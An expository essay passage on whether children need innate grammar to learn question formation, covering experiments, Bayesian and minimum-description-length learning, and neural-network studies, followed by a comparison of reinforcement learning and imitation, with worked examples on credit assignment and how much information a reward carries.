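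The children, especially the younger ones, formed many of the questions incorrectly. Often a child said the auxiliary twice, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Others started again halfway through, as in "Is the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse, is he happy?" But no child asked "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?", which the first-auxiliary rule would produce.

The doubled auxiliaries make this harder to interpret. In five of the six sentences both auxiliaries were "is", so when a child added an extra "is" at the front, we can't tell which one she had copied. She might have copied the first "is" and forgotten to delete it from its original position. Crain and Nakayama ran a second experiment on these errors and concluded that the children were not using the first-auxiliary rule.

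The correct answers are ambiguous too, because a child who always moved the *last* auxiliary would have got all six questions right. The experiment addressed this with a control sentence, "The big dog is scaring the cat that is shaking". Moving the last auxiliary there gives nonsense, and 26 of the 28 responses were grammatical. The experiment could not exclude the psychologist Steven Pinker's suggestion that children may simply avoid moving words out of relative clauses because those clauses usually contain background information.

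Later work weakened the central finding. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008), in *Is structure dependence an innate constraint?*, ran two similar experiments, and some children occasionally made the error that was missing from the earlier results. They also note that simple neural networks avoid it without any knowledge of clauses. A network that has learned which words tend to follow others assigns a very low probability to "who watching", because people hardly ever say it. In the same year, Xuân-Nga Cao Kam and colleagues showed that this success depends on an accident of English, which also uses "who" and "that" in other constructions, where "is" often follows them. On other kinds of question, word pairs were a poor guide to the correct form. So word pairs may explain why children avoided the error in Crain and Nakayama's sentences, but they do not explain how children learn to form questions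 in general.

Premise 2 is better supported. According to *Teaching the unlearnable* (Ambridge, Rowland and Gummery, 2020), the psychologist Brian MacWhinney searched roughly three million utterances addressed to children and found only one yes/no question with a relative clause. He did find hundreds of questions such as "Where is the dog that you like?", which might help a child less directly. Children are also slow to master yes/no questions with relative clauses, and at six or seven they still get only about 65% of them right.

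### Learning from silence

Premise 3 claims that general-purpose learning would not be enough. The main reason to doubt this is that children learn many restrictions that no innate principle could supply. English speakers say "I like singing", "I like to sing" and "I enjoy singing", but not "I enjoy to sing". As Vitányi and Chater argue, this difference between "like" and "enjoy" is an arbitrary fact about two English words, so children must learn it from what they hear. Perhaps they notice that nobody says "enjoy to".

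A small calculation shows how much a learner can infer from not hearing certain forms. Suppose a child is deciding between a narrow rule that allows 10 forms and a broad rule that allows those 10 and another 30. At first she thinks the broad rule is 100 times as likely, perhaps because it is simpler. She then hears five examples, all among the 10.

If speakers draw their examples at random from everything their language allows, each particular form has a probability of 1/10 under the narrow rule and 1/40 under the broad one. Each example is therefore four times as probable under the narrow rule, and the ratio for all five is

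(1/10)⁵ ÷ (1/40)⁵ = 4⁵ = 1,024.

Her odds were 100 to 1 for the broad rule. Multiplying them by the evidence from the five examples gives 1,024 to 100, or about 10 to 1, for the narrow rule. None of the examples contradicts the broad rule, but if that rule were right, it would be a surprising coincidence that speakers used none of the other 30 forms.

Now suppose that a linguist who knows nothing about the language writes a list of forms, and a native speaker ticks the acceptable ones. The first five happen to be among the 10, and they all get ticks. Both rules predict those ticks with certainty, and the linguist's choice of forms was equally probable under either rule because it did not depend on the language. The ratio is therefore 1 for each example and 1⁵ = 1 for all five, so the odds remain 100 to 1 for the broad rule. The other 30 forms are missing because of how she wrote her list,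 which has nothing to do with the grammar.

In each case the learner has the same five acceptable forms but draws the opposite conclusion. Learning from the absence of a form works only if the learner is right about how the examples were selected.

What children hear is closer to a random draw than to the linguist's list, because people speak to say things and use whatever forms their language gives them. But they use some forms more often than others. If the broad rule's extra forms would make up only 1% of what people said, each example would favour the narrow rule by a factor of only 1/0.99, and the child would need about 690 examples, instead of five, to reach the same ratio of 1,024. The calculation also assumes that the examples are independent, so a parent who says "What's that?" fifty times a day provides far fewer than fifty pieces of evidence about English.

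A child would have serious difficulty learning which questions are wrong from the fact that she never hears them. She never hears "Is the dog that barking is hungry?", but she hardly ever hears "Is the dog that is barking hungry?" either. If long questions of any kind are that rare, she can learn almost nothing from the absence of the bad ones. She can, however, learn not to say "enjoy to sing" from never hearing it, because people often talk about enjoying things.

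### Choosing the shortest description

The child in the calculation compared only two rules, but a real learner could invent endlessly many. Hsu, Chater and Vitányi propose that learners choose the grammar that gives the shortest total description of what they have heard. The total is the length of the grammar plus the length of the sentences when encoded using that grammar. An efficient code uses log₂(1/*p*) binary digits, or bits, for a sentence of probability *p*, so a grammar that makes the observed sentences probable keeps their code short.

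With the same 10 and 40 forms, each example takes log₂ 40 ≈ 5.3 bits to encode under the broad rule and log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 under the narrow one, so the narrow rule saves 2 bits per example. Starting odds of 100 to 1 against the narrow rule correspond to it taking log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 more bits to write down. After three examples it has saved 6 bits, which is not enough to make up the difference, but after four it has saved 8. A learner of this sort starts with a simple rule that is too broad and adds the restriction once it has heard enough examples, which fits what children do with "deaded" much better than Berwick's cautious learner does.

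*The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2010) describes how this works for a real restriction. People say "I'm gonna leave" but not "I'm gonna the store". A grammar that lets "going to" contract anywhere needs extra code every time someone says "going to the store" to record that the speaker did not contract it. A grammar with the restriction doesn't need that code, so each "going to the store" makes up for a little of the code needed to state the restriction.

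Hsu and Chater had applied the method to 17 such restrictions, using a 385-million-word collection of American English to estimate how many years of exposure a learner would need for each. Some took only a few years, but the restriction on "wanna", which rules out "Which team do you wanna win?", took 3,800. The absolute figures mean little, because they depend on assumptions about how the learner writes down grammars, and 90% of the collection was written English, where "wanna" is rare. Changing one of those assumptions can halve the figures, but 1,900 years is still too long. Adults reject "Which team do you wanna win?", so they must get the restriction from something other than the absence of such uses of "wanna". Nativists explain it by an innate principle about missing subjects. It might also follow from a more general regularity that children can learn faster.

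To test whether people learn this way, Hsu and colleagues asked 97 native speakers to rate a good and a bad sentence for each of the 17 constructions. They expected people to be surest about the restrictions that were easiest to learn according to the method, and they report a correlation of 0.35 with *p* = 0.0045. If the correlation is across the 17 constructions, a value of 0.35 would have a *p*-value of about 0.17, so one of the two reported figures may be a misprint. The result is weak support at best, though a simple count of how often each construction occurred did no better, with a correlation of −0.08.

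The theoretical results are stronger. Hsu and colleagues prove that if sentences are independent random draws from any probability distribution that a computer could calculate, there is an algorithm with no built-in knowledge of language that will almost surely end up with exactly the right distribution. This doesn't contradict Gold, whose learner had to succeed on every possible list, including one arranged to mislead it. Random draws would practically never produce such a list. But Perfors cites a 1988 proof by Dana Angluin that adding probabilities doesn't enlarge the set of learnable languages unless the learner can assume something about the distribution.

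The theorem also puts no limit on how many sentences the learner will need, and it assumes that sentences are independent of one another, which real sentences are not. The 2013 paper relaxes this assumption, but its ideal learner uses a measure of simplicity that no computer can calculate exactly. Together these results refute the claim that learning restrictions from positive evidence is logically impossible, but they do not show that a child could do it with a few million sentences.

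Anne Hsu and colleagues trace the disagreement to two ideas of what the learner is doing. A *discriminative* learner tries to find the boundary between good and bad sentences. If every sentence it meets is good, it can't tell where the boundary lies. A *generative* learner tries to work out the process that produces the sentences, so it can treat the absence of a form as evidence about that process. In 2009 Hsu and Thomas Griffiths found that people can do either. They taught adults a small artificial language in which one verb never appeared in a certain word order. People tended to treat that order as wrong for the verb when their task was to learn the language from a speaker, but were more willing to accept it when their task was to sort sentences into good and bad ones.

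### Learning the constraint from other sentences

Even if a child learns nothing from the absence of long questions, the child might, contrary to premise 5, learn something more general from other sentences and apply it to questions. In 2011 Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier tested this possibility with an ideal learner that compared several types of grammar on sentences spoken to a child. Some of the grammars treated sentences as flat strings of word types, and others built them from phrases inside phrases. Given enough sentences, the learner selected the grammars with phrases because they described the data more compactly, even though the data included no long questions of the critical kind. A learner that has concluded that English is built from phrases has reason to expect its question rule to refer to phrases too. But Perfors and her colleagues had supplied both types of grammar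 in advance, so the learner only had to choose phrase structure, not invent it.

Ambridge and colleagues proposed a less abstract route in 2020. Children hear many questions like "Is the bird cleaning?" and could form the pattern "Is [THING] [ACTION]ing?" They also hear phrases like "the bird who's big". Because that phrase names a thing, it can fill the [THING] slot, which gives "Is the bird who's big cleaning?" Both appear in recordings of twelve English children aged two and three, which contain about 1,300 questions of the form "Is X Ying?", 17 phrases with exactly the same form as "the bird who's big", and many similar phrases.

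To test the idea, Ambridge and colleagues gave five training sessions to 122 children aged four to six. All of them practised simple questions. Half also practised phrases like "the bird who's sad", while the others practised "the sad bird". Contrary to the main prediction, the two groups ended up about equally good at asking new long questions, although the children trained on "who's" phrases did better on their first attempt and doubled the auxiliary less often. Many of the children seem to have known the construction already, which left little for the training to add, so the result counts only slightly against the idea.

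A more basic question about this account is where children get the habit of treating phrases as units. A child who puts "the bird who's big" into a slot she has mostly seen filled by "the bird" or "it" is already treating the phrase as a single unit. She will never pull the "is" out of the relative clause, because she isn't moving auxiliaries at all. That explains the missing error very well, but it assumes the habit, which Chomsky's followers would say is the innate part.

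### Hard exclusions and soft biases

Even if a child's preference for phrases is innate, it could be a soft bias rather than a hard exclusion. A soft bias gives the disfavoured rule a low starting probability that examples can raise, whereas a hard exclusion gives it a probability of zero, which no number of examples can change. Under a soft bias, if a learner begins with odds of a trillion to one against a rule, and each example favours that rule by a factor of 4, the rule becomes more likely than not after 20 examples.

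Ordinary development cannot show whether children are unable to learn the first-auxiliary rule or only biased against it, because children learning English never get evidence for that rule. The direct test is to teach people the supposedly excluded pattern. If they learn it, even slowly, it was not strictly excluded. If they fail, it may have been, or the bias against it may have been too strong for the amount of teaching they received. A failure is more informative when the same people easily learn a similar permitted pattern from the same number of examples.

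In 2003, Mariacristina Musso and colleagues taught German speakers some real rules of Italian and Japanese, and some invented rules that no known language has, such as always placing the negative word after the third word of the sentence. People learned both kinds, but activity in Broca's area, a brain region important for grammar, rose only as they got better at the real rules. Nativists can reply that the learners solved the invented rules as puzzles, and that only the brain's language system excludes such rules. That may be true, but it makes the nativest claim much harder to test, since behaviour alone can no longer refute it.

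In other experiments, researchers withhold evidence and observe how people fill the gap. In 2014 Jennifer Culbertson and David Adger taught English speakers an artificial language in which words like "blue", "two" and "these" all followed the noun, but never showed them two such words together. When people had to combine them, most put the adjective nearest the noun and "these" furthest away. This reverses the English order but keeps the adjective close to the noun, as most languages do. The participants might still have been relying on English. In 2024 Alexander Martin and colleagues, including Culbertson and Adger, repeated the experiment with speakers of Kîîtharaka, a Kenyan language that puts "these" next to the noun and the adjective further out. These speakers showed the same preference as the English speakers, against the pattern of their own language.

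These speakers are unlikely to have learned that preference from the word order they grew up with. But they and every other child in their community had learned the disfavoured order as their first language, so the preference is a soft bias that doesn't prevent children from learning that order.

Children's mistakes about meaning provide a second case. Dupre describes how English speakers understand "Ted did not order pasta or sushi" to mean that he ordered neither. Adult Mandarin speakers understand the word-for-word equivalent to mean that he left out at least one of the two. Young children learning Mandarin start with the English reading, which they cannot have copied from their parents. This is a sensible starting point because the English reading is true in fewer situations. If it is wrong, they will eventually hear someone use the sentence when Ted ordered one of the two, and can correct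 themselves. A child who started with the Mandarin reading while learning English would never hear anything that contradicted it. Researchers have reported the same pattern in Japanese, Russian and Turkish, although in a related Korean case children seem to pick a reading at random. The Mandarin learners eventually adopt the adult reading, so data can overcome this bias too.

### What neural networks add

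Researchers can train a neural network on an impossible language, which they cannot do with a child. They can also test premise 3 directly by giving a network roughly what a child hears and seeing which rule it learns. If the network fails to learn the right rule, that shows only that this kind of network is not enough to learn it from that input.

In 2023 Aditya Yedetore and colleagues trained two standard types of network, neither designed to favour phrase structure, on under ten million words of speech to children. The networks became good at predicting the next word, but when they were tested on questions, their behaviour fitted the first-auxiliary rule better than the main-clause rule. This supports premise 3 for learners of that kind. However, the networks had only text, while a child also hears intonation and can see what people are talking about.

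Other studies from the same year did find networks that came to prefer the main-clause rule. Aaron Mueller and Tal Linzen trained transformers on large amounts of text and then taught them to turn statements into questions, using only examples that fitted both rules. With enough earlier training, the transformers preferred the main-clause rule, and they needed about a tenth as much text when it was speech to children rather than web pages or Wikipedia. Shikhar Murty and colleagues found that transformers trained from scratch on artificial question data could also switch to the main-clause rule if training continued long after they had stopped making mistakes on familiar sentences. A network can therefore acquire a preference for structure, whereas under premise 5 children do not acquire theirs. But whether a network does so depends on the details of the network and its training, and nobody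 has shown that children's learning resembles that of the networks that succeeded.

Learning a general pattern from particular cases is not automatic either. Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, trained small transformers on sentences about invented objects. Objects with the same name always had the same shape, while their colours and textures varied. Children who learn words like this come to expect that a new name will also go with a shape. The transformers got every trained name right, but scored between 50% and 52% on new names, where guessing would score 50%. An ideal statistical learner recovered the general pattern from the same data. However, the test on new names involved choosing which of two shapes belonged to an unfamiliar object, and no learner could have known that unless it had first been given an example of the object. A more informative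 test used a version where some objects shared a texture instead. The networks chose the right word almost every time if they saw the usual sentence pattern, but did worse than chance if they saw only the name. They had learned the sentence pattern rather than what kind of object each name referred to.

The work on impossible languages began as a reply to Chomsky, who had claimed with two co-authors in 2023 that language models learn humanly possible and impossible languages with equal ease, and so we can learn nothing about human language from them. In 2024 Julie Kallini and colleagues made several altered versions of a collection of about 100 million words of English, and trained a small GPT-2 language model from scratch on each. In some versions they scrambled the word order. In another they moved the marker that shows whether a verb is singular or plural to four words after the verb,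 so that a learner would have to count. The models had the most trouble with the scrambled versions. They learned the counting version quite well, but a little less efficiently than a version with the marker right after the verb.

Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that this comparison misses the point of Chomsky's claim. Neither the rule that puts the marker right after the verb nor the counting rule refers to phrases. The models may simply connect neighbouring words more easily than distant ones. A better test would compare counting four words with skipping one whole phrase.

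Attempts to extend the experiment to other languages have produced conflicting results. Xiulin Yang and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 on twelve languages and found that it mostly learned a real language more easily than altered versions of it, but learned some altered languages more easily than other real ones. They concluded that the model has some of the same biases as humans, but weaker. Later that year, Imry Ziv and colleagues applied the same method to a wider range of languages and alterations and found that GPT-2 usually learned the real and altered versions equally easily. At least for this model, any preference for real languages is slight and depends on the alterations tested. Much larger commercial models form complicated English questions without difficulty, but they were trained on thousands of times more words than any child will hear.

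### What one can call innate

Some evidence for an innate contribution is independent of question formation. Dupre describes deaf children in families that do not sign. They invent their own gesture systems, called home sign, which have some of the structure of spoken languages even though nobody gave the children a language to copy. When deaf children in Nicaragua came together and began to sign with one another, a full language developed within a few decades, with features its first users had never encountered. Another often-cited case is the children of people who communicate in a *pidgin*, a simplified mixture of several languages. These children can speak a richer language than their parents do, but linguists disagree about this case because the children may also have heard their parents' original languages.

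Children who get almost no examples of language still produce structure, so they must contribute something themselves. This is good evidence that some of what shapes human language is innate, but that contribution may not be specific to language. Children who invent signs also understand who did what to whom in an event and want to be understood, and both could affect how they order their signs.

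In his later work, Chomsky reduced the innate part that he thinks is specific to language mainly to one operation, Merge, which combines two expressions into a larger one. If children build sentences by Merge, their grammar contains phrases before it contains any word order, so a rule about the first auxiliary in a string would have nothing to refer to. This would truly exclude such a rule without requiring a list of forbidden rules. The exclusion would have to apply to grammar and not to thought in general, because the people in Musso's experiment could count to the third word.

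Children favour rules that refer to phrases, even with very few relevant examples, and part of the reason is probably innate. But the evidence doesn't show that they are unable to learn the first-auxiliary rule. Some children occasionally make the error that the rule predicts, and when a community's language goes against a human preference, its children learn the language anyway. To show that children cannot learn the rule, someone would need to find children who heard plenty of questions formed by it and still failed to learn it. No known language forms questions that way, but this could be because children cannot learn the rule or because they merely find it hard and each generation drifts away from it.

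## How reward selects behaviour and assigns credit

A program that learns only from reward can find out that an action is good only by taking it, so what it learns depends on which actions it was already likely to try. A child learning a language also has examples from the people around her, so she can learn an unusual word order however unlikely she would have been to invent it.

### Answers and grades

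Sutton and Barto describe the difference in terms of two kinds of feedback. *Instructive* feedback gives the learner the right answer, which is the same whatever the learner did. *Evaluative* feedback grades the answer the learner gave, so it depends entirely on that answer and doesn't show whether another would have earned a better grade.

Barto (1995) points out in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that a neural network learning from correct answers receives an error with a direction, while an evaluative signal gives at most the size of the error. Suppose a blindfolded person throws darts at a point on a wall. If a friend calls out "ten centimetres too low", the thrower knows how to correct the next throw. If the friend calls out only "ten centimetres off", the thrower has to try something a little different and hear whether the distance shrinks. Barto prefers to call this second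 kind of learning "generate-and-test" rather than "trial and error", because people confuse it with learning from correct answers, which also involves making errors and reducing them.

By this standard, a parent's "That's right" is evaluative, while the sentences a child overhears are closer to instruction, because they don't depend on what the child said.

To compare ways of learning from rewards alone, Sutton and Barto simulated 2,000 problems, each with ten slot-machine levers that paid different amounts on average. Payouts also varied from pull to pull, so a single pull could mislead. A program that always pulled the lever with the best record found the best lever in only about a third of the problems. In the others, its first pulls of that lever had paid badly and it never went back. A program that pulled a random lever one time in ten usually found the best lever, but could never pull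 it more than 91% of the time because nine in ten of its random pulls went to other levers. A program told which lever was best would not have needed random pulls.

### Two update rules

A network that chooses between actions first gives each one a number, called its *logit*, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

π(a|s) = exp(z_a) / Σ_b exp(z_b),

where z_a is the logit of action a and the sum runs over all the available actions. Raising one logit makes that action more likely and all the others less likely.

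If someone demonstrates an action a* in situation s, the network can learn from the example by changing its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, in proportion to

∇ log π(a*|s).

The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, which lists how quickly the logarithm of the probability rises as each weight increases. Moving the weights a small step in the direction of the gradient makes a* more likely.

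If the network learns from reward instead, the change is proportional to

(R − b) ∇ log π(a|s).

Here a is the action the learner took, R is the reward that followed, and b is a baseline, often the average of earlier rewards. The action becomes more likely if the reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below. Sutton and Barto show that this rule, a version of an algorithm called REINFORCE, changes the weights on average in the direction that increases the expected reward. This holds for any baseline that doesn't depend on the action taken, but a well-chosen one makes learning much steadier. When Sutton and Barto set the average reward across ten levers to about 4, a program with no baseline learned considerably more slowly, because nearly every pull made the chosen lever more likely to be chosen again.

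A hypothetical learner can choose among three actions, A, B and C. It rarely chooses C, although C earns twice as much as either of the others. The last two columns of the table show how each rule changes the logits, before multiplication by a step size that sets how fast the network learns.

| Action | Probability | Reward | Average change from one try | Change from one demonstration of C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
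| A | 0.90 | 1 | −0.00009 | −0.90 |
| B | 0.0999 | 1 | −0.00001 | −0.0999 |
| C | 0.0001 | 2 | +0.0001 | +0.9999 |

When the learner takes an action, its logit changes by (R − b)(1 − π), where R is the reward, b is the baseline and π is the action's probability. The average change in C's logit, over all the actions the learner might take, is C's probability (0.0001) times the amount by which C's reward exceeds the average reward of 1.0001. That amount is 0.9999, so the average change is about 0.0001. A demonstration of C changes its logit by 1 − 0.0001 = 0.9999, or 10,000 times as much.

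Under the reward rule with a baseline of 1, trying C changes its logit by (2 − 1) × 0.9999, exactly as much as a demonstration does. But the learner tries C only once in 10,000 times on average, so the probability that it never tries C in 1,000 tries is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.90. In that case the learner ends up exactly as it began, because A and B both earn the baseline. By contrast, seven demonstrations with a step size of 1 would raise the probability of C from 0.0001 to about 0.66.

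Nothing excludes C or penalises it, but the learner would probably never do C in those 1,000 tries. Someone watching might wrongly conclude that it cannot do C, or that training has taught it not to.

A and B receive the same reward, so it gives the learner no reason to prefer either. A is nine times as common only because it started that way. In the table, A's logit falls faster than B's because A is more common. If the baseline were 0, each try would strengthen whatever the learner had just done, and its preference between A and B could drift by chance. A demonstrator who always did A would provide information that the reward doesn't. Similarly, simple questions fit both of the child's rules for forming them, so they give her no reason to prefer either.

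Designers can make a learner try more things. In one of Sutton and Barto's methods, a program choosing among ten levers starts with an estimate of each lever's payout that is far above any real payout. Each pull lowers the estimate for that lever, so the program moves on to others and soon tries all ten. This method works for ten levers, but there are too many possible thousand-word essays for a program to try them all.

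### Selection by consequences

Sutton and Barto describe trial-and-error learning as both *selectional* and *associative*. The learner tries alternatives, selects among them by comparing their results, and associates the ones it selects with particular situations.

In the 1890s, the psychologist Edward Thorndike shut hungry cats in boxes with food in view outside. A cat would claw at everything until it happened to hit the string or loop that opened the door. Over repeated trials, the time it needed to escape fell, in one case from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. The cat had selected one movement from many and associated it with being in that box. Learning from labelled examples also involves association, but not selection, because the label makes a search unnecessary.

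In the early 1960s Donald Michie described MENACE, a machine made of matchboxes that combined selection with association to play tic-tac-toe. Each position in the game had its own box of coloured beads, and each colour stood for a move. The operator chose a move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After the game, the operator added beads to the boxes used if the machine had done well, or removed some if it had done badly. Selection took place among the beads in each box, and having a separate box for each position provided the association.

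In his 1981 article "Selection by Consequences", Skinner argued that the same kind of cause works in the evolution of species, the conditioning of individual animals and the development of cultures. In each case, variants arise and their consequences affect which ones become common. This explains how behaviour can seem to aim at a future result when only past results have shaped it. On this account, a rat that seems to press a bar to get food does so because earlier presses brought food.

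Natural selection is a good comparison for learning from reward, but the two differ in several ways. For example, natural selection is not associative in Sutton and Barto's sense. It changes which organisms exist, whereas reward can change what a single organism does in one situation without changing what it does in others.

Rare variants also fare differently in a population than in a learner. Suppose A, B and C were types of bacteria in a large population, in the same proportions as before, and C left twice as many offspring as the others. The odds of picking a C from the population would double with every generation, and C would be in the majority after 14. Even a rare type has members that reproduce in every generation, whereas in the learner C is only an action with a small probability, and it has no effect until the learner takes it.

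The source of variation also differs. Mutations occur whether or not they would be useful, but a learner draws its next try from a policy that earlier rewards have changed. As A comes to dominate, the learner tries other things less often, so learning from reward tends to reduce the variety it needs. MENACE is an extreme case, because experience can rule out a move entirely. If the operator removes the last bead of some colour from a box and never replaces it, the machine can never again make the corresponding move from that position, however good the move was.

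Natural selection acts on the whole organism. Sutton and Barto compare their tic-tac-toe program with an evolutionary method that plays many games with a fixed strategy and counts the wins. This method credits all of a winning strategy's moves, including replies to positions that never came up. A program that learns during play can use what happened in each game, but it has to work out which of its actions mattered.

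### Which action earned the reward

MENACE's operator treated every move in a game the same way. Engineers often do something similar when they train language models on problems whose answers a computer can check. The model writes a long answer, the computer marks the final result right or wrong, and the training program applies that one score to every token, so the same R − b multiplies each token's gradient in the update rule.

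If the model makes an arithmetic slip and later corrects it, a passing score strengthens the slip along with the correction, but much of this misplaced credit averages out over many answers. Suppose the model makes a certain slip in 20% of its answers to a problem, and answers with the slip pass 30% of the time, while those without it pass 60% of the time. The overall pass rate is 54%, which can serve as the baseline. Each time the slip appears in a passing answer, it gets a credit of 1 − 0.54 = 0.46, but its average credit over all its appearances is 0.30 − 0.54 = −0.24. Training therefore tends to remove the slip, even though no single score identifies it.

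The drawback is noise, which means the model needs many answers before the average becomes clear. A habit that makes no difference to the result gets an average of zero, so, as with A and B, the score alone doesn't consistently favour keeping or dropping it.

An older idea is to give recent actions more credit. The psychologist Clark Hull proposed that each action leaves a trace in an animal's nervous system that fades to almost nothing within 30 to 40 seconds, and that reward strengthens the actions whose traces remain. Many programs use similar fading traces to assign credit. This is reasonable when a rat presses a lever and is soon rewarded, but it works poorly when a chess player loses because of a mistake in the opening, since the later moves get most of the blame.

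A *value function* offers a better solution. It estimates how much reward the learner can expect from each situation onwards, so the learner can assess a move before the game ends. The table of winning chances in the tic-tac-toe program is an example. After each step, the learner calculates

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where V(s) is the value of the situation before the step, V(s′) is the value of the one after it, and r is any reward received on the way. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps later than another of the same size counts for about 37% as much.

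Suppose the program is in a position worth 0.8 and makes a careless move that leaves it in one worth 0.3. With no reward yet and γ = 1, δ = −0.5, which weakens the careless move immediately. A score for the whole game would strengthen that move if the opponent then blundered and the program won. The dopamine signal in young zebra finches behaves somewhat like δ.

In many systems, an *actor* chooses actions and a separate *critic* learns the value function, and δ replaces R − b in the actor's update. Barto describes this as learning to improve the feedback as well as the behaviour. The critic learns from the same rewards as the actor, so it can be wrong. If it overrates a position, the actor gets credit for reaching it. Sutton and Barto accept this risk because a critic's estimates usually make learning faster and less noisy than waiting for the final score.

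### Which weights to change

Even when it is clear which action deserves credit, the learner still needs a way to determine which of its weights to change. Sutton and Barto call this *structural* credit assignment. In an artificial network, the backpropagation algorithm calculates ∇ log π for every weight by working backwards from the action's probability. The more a weight influenced that probability, the more it changes. The calculation is the same whether the action came from a demonstrator or from the learner.

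It is less clear how a brain could do this. Sutton and Barto discuss a simpler scheme, in which every unit in a network receives the same reward signal and adjusts only its own connections. Take a unit that either fires (a = 1) or does not (a = 0), and whose inputs give it a probability p of firing. The connection that carries input x changes in proportion to

δ(a − p)x.

When the result is good, a unit's active connections become stronger if it fired and weaker if it stayed silent, making it more likely to repeat what it did in similar circumstances. Inactive connections (x = 0) do not change. The reward does not indicate whether any one unit's firing helped, because the effects of all the other units obscure it. Sutton and Barto report that the whole group can still improve, provided each unit can learn from a very noisy signal. The scheme resembles giving every token in an answer the same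 score, but it spreads the score across the parts of the learner instead of across time.

The A, B, C example is simpler than most real cases because it treats the logits as three separate numbers, so C can gain only if the learner tries it or if A and B earn less than the baseline. A large network uses the same weights in many situations, so a reward for another action in another situation may change weights that C depends on. C may then become more or less likely even if the learner never tries it. Whether this happens depends on what the network treats as similar, which is part of its inductive bias.

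### How much a score can carry

The two kinds of learning also differ in how many bits of information they give the learner. In the example, a demonstration of C carries log₂(1/0.0001), or about 13.3 bits, because the learner had given C a probability of only 0.0001. The reward from a single try carries only about 0.0015 bits on average, because it is almost always 1.

The gap is much larger for language models. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts the information in one token of text at no more than about 16 bits, enough to identify it in a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000. A model that already predicts text well can infer most of this from the context, so late in training a new token provides about 3 bits, and 10,000 tokens provide roughly 30,000. If the model writes an answer of that length itself and is graded pass or fail, the grade provides at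 most one bit, and the answer's tokens add no new information because the model produced them.

A pass/fail score provides at most one bit of information, and only when the model passes half the time. At a pass rate of 1%, the score provides about 0.08 bits on average, since failure is nearly certain. On tasks that require a million tokens of output, the score provides at most about a three-millionth of the information in the same amount of text.

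These figures are upper limits, as Oxford AIGI acknowledges. A model may absorb little of the information in a text, and much of what it does absorb is worthless, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a web forum. A pass or fail result, by contrast, concerns exactly what the trainers care about. Graded scores can carry more than one bit, although it isn't obvious that a model could use many more.

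It is still unclear why reward has worked so well with so little information. Oxford AIGI guesses that reward teaches narrow skills in depth while text teaches broadly. DeepMind trained agents by reward to play Atari video games, but learning one game usually made it harder for an agent to learn another. Its superhuman Go player could not have played tic-tac-toe. Reward may also work well because one bit can be very useful to a learner that already has good candidates. If a model can write two different proofs and only one is right, a single score can be enough to choose between them, although it could not have supplied either proof.

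The ceiling applies only to the score, not to experience as a whole. An agent also sees what happens after it acts, and it can learn to predict this with or without reward. Sutton and Barto classify this as supervised learning, because each situation has the next one as its label. The rats that explored a maze without food presumably learned this way.

### Where imitation and reinforcement meet

The two update rules have the same gradient in them, and in one special case they coincide. Suppose a demonstrator chooses the actions instead of the learner, each demonstrated action gets a reward of 1, and the baseline is 0. Then

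(R − b) ∇ log π(a|s) = (1 − 0) ∇ log π(a*|s) = ∇ log π(a*|s),

which is the rule for learning from an example. In this formal sense, imitation is reinforcement learning with someone else's actions and a reward that never varies.

The demonstrator's choice of actions does all the teaching here. If the learner chose its own actions and still always received 1, the average update would be

Σ_a π(a|s) ∇ log π(a|s) = ∇ Σ_a π(a|s) = ∇ 1 = 0,

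because the probabilities of all the actions always add up to 1. A learner that gets the same reward for everything it does learns nothing on average. Changing who acts also has a cost. The proof that the reward rule increases expected reward assumes that the learner's own policy chose the actions, so it no longer applies when a demonstrator chooses them.

Patel made an informal version of this argument in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, written after he interviewed Sutton in 2025. Sutton had contrasted learning from what happens when you act with learning from what a person did in some situation, and said that language models learn in the second way. Patel replied that the two are continuous. He wrote that imitation is "just short horizon RL", with an episode one token long. The model guesses the next token and gets a reward that depends on how well it predicted the real one.

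To make this literal, suppose the model draws a token at random from its own probabilities and gets a reward of 1 if it matches the text and 0 if not. With no baseline, the average update is

π(a*|s) ∇ log π(a*|s).

This update points in the same direction as the imitation update, but the extra factor π(a*|s) makes it smaller. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, the difference hardly matters. If the probability is 0.0001, as for C, the update is 10,000 times smaller.

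Setting the reward for a match to 1/π(a*|s), which is 10,000 for C, cancels the factor and makes the average update exactly equal to the imitation update. But the model would still have to guess C before it received any reward, and nine times out of ten it would make 1,000 guesses without doing so. Ordinary training on text avoids this problem because the text already contains the correct token.

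Learning from reward and learning from examples can lead to different behaviour, even when the reward is 1 for each match with what a person says. Suppose that in some context people say "sofa" 70% of the time and "couch" 30% of the time. An imitator learns to use both words at those rates, so its guesses match what people say 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). A learner that maximises reward always says "sofa", because that matches 70% of the time.

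So Patel is right that the methods belong to one mathematical family, but they differ in what the feedback depends on. An example can teach an action that the learner would never have tried, whereas a reward can teach an action only if the learner tries it first or generalises to it from something else. But a reward can also show that an action is better than anything the demonstrator does. If the demonstrator always does A, an imitator will copy A perfectly and have no way of finding out that C earns twice the reward.

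Patel's more important argument is that the two kinds of learning complement each other. He accepts that a model trained on text learns what a person was likely to say rather than what is true, but he thinks this obviously helps the model learn from the truth later. As evidence, he cites models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad after reinforcement learning, which he argues they could not have done without first learning from human text. Sutton had disagreed when Patel put a similar idea to him in the interview.

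The three-action example supports Patel's point. If imitation raises the probability of C from 0.0001 to only 0.05, the chance of missing it in 100 tries falls from 99% to about 0.6%, and reward can then raise the probability further. This works even if the demonstrator prefers other actions, as long as it sometimes chooses C.

Patel's own counterexample is Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo started from records of human games, while its successor AlphaZero learned from scratch and became the stronger player. Human examples were therefore unnecessary for Go, but Go is unusually easy to start learning from reward alone. When a program plays against itself, one side wins every game, so it gets useful scores from the start even if both sides play at random. A program that answered an Olympiad problem with random tokens would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would get the same score almost every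 time.

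## Which goals a reward-trained agent can end up with

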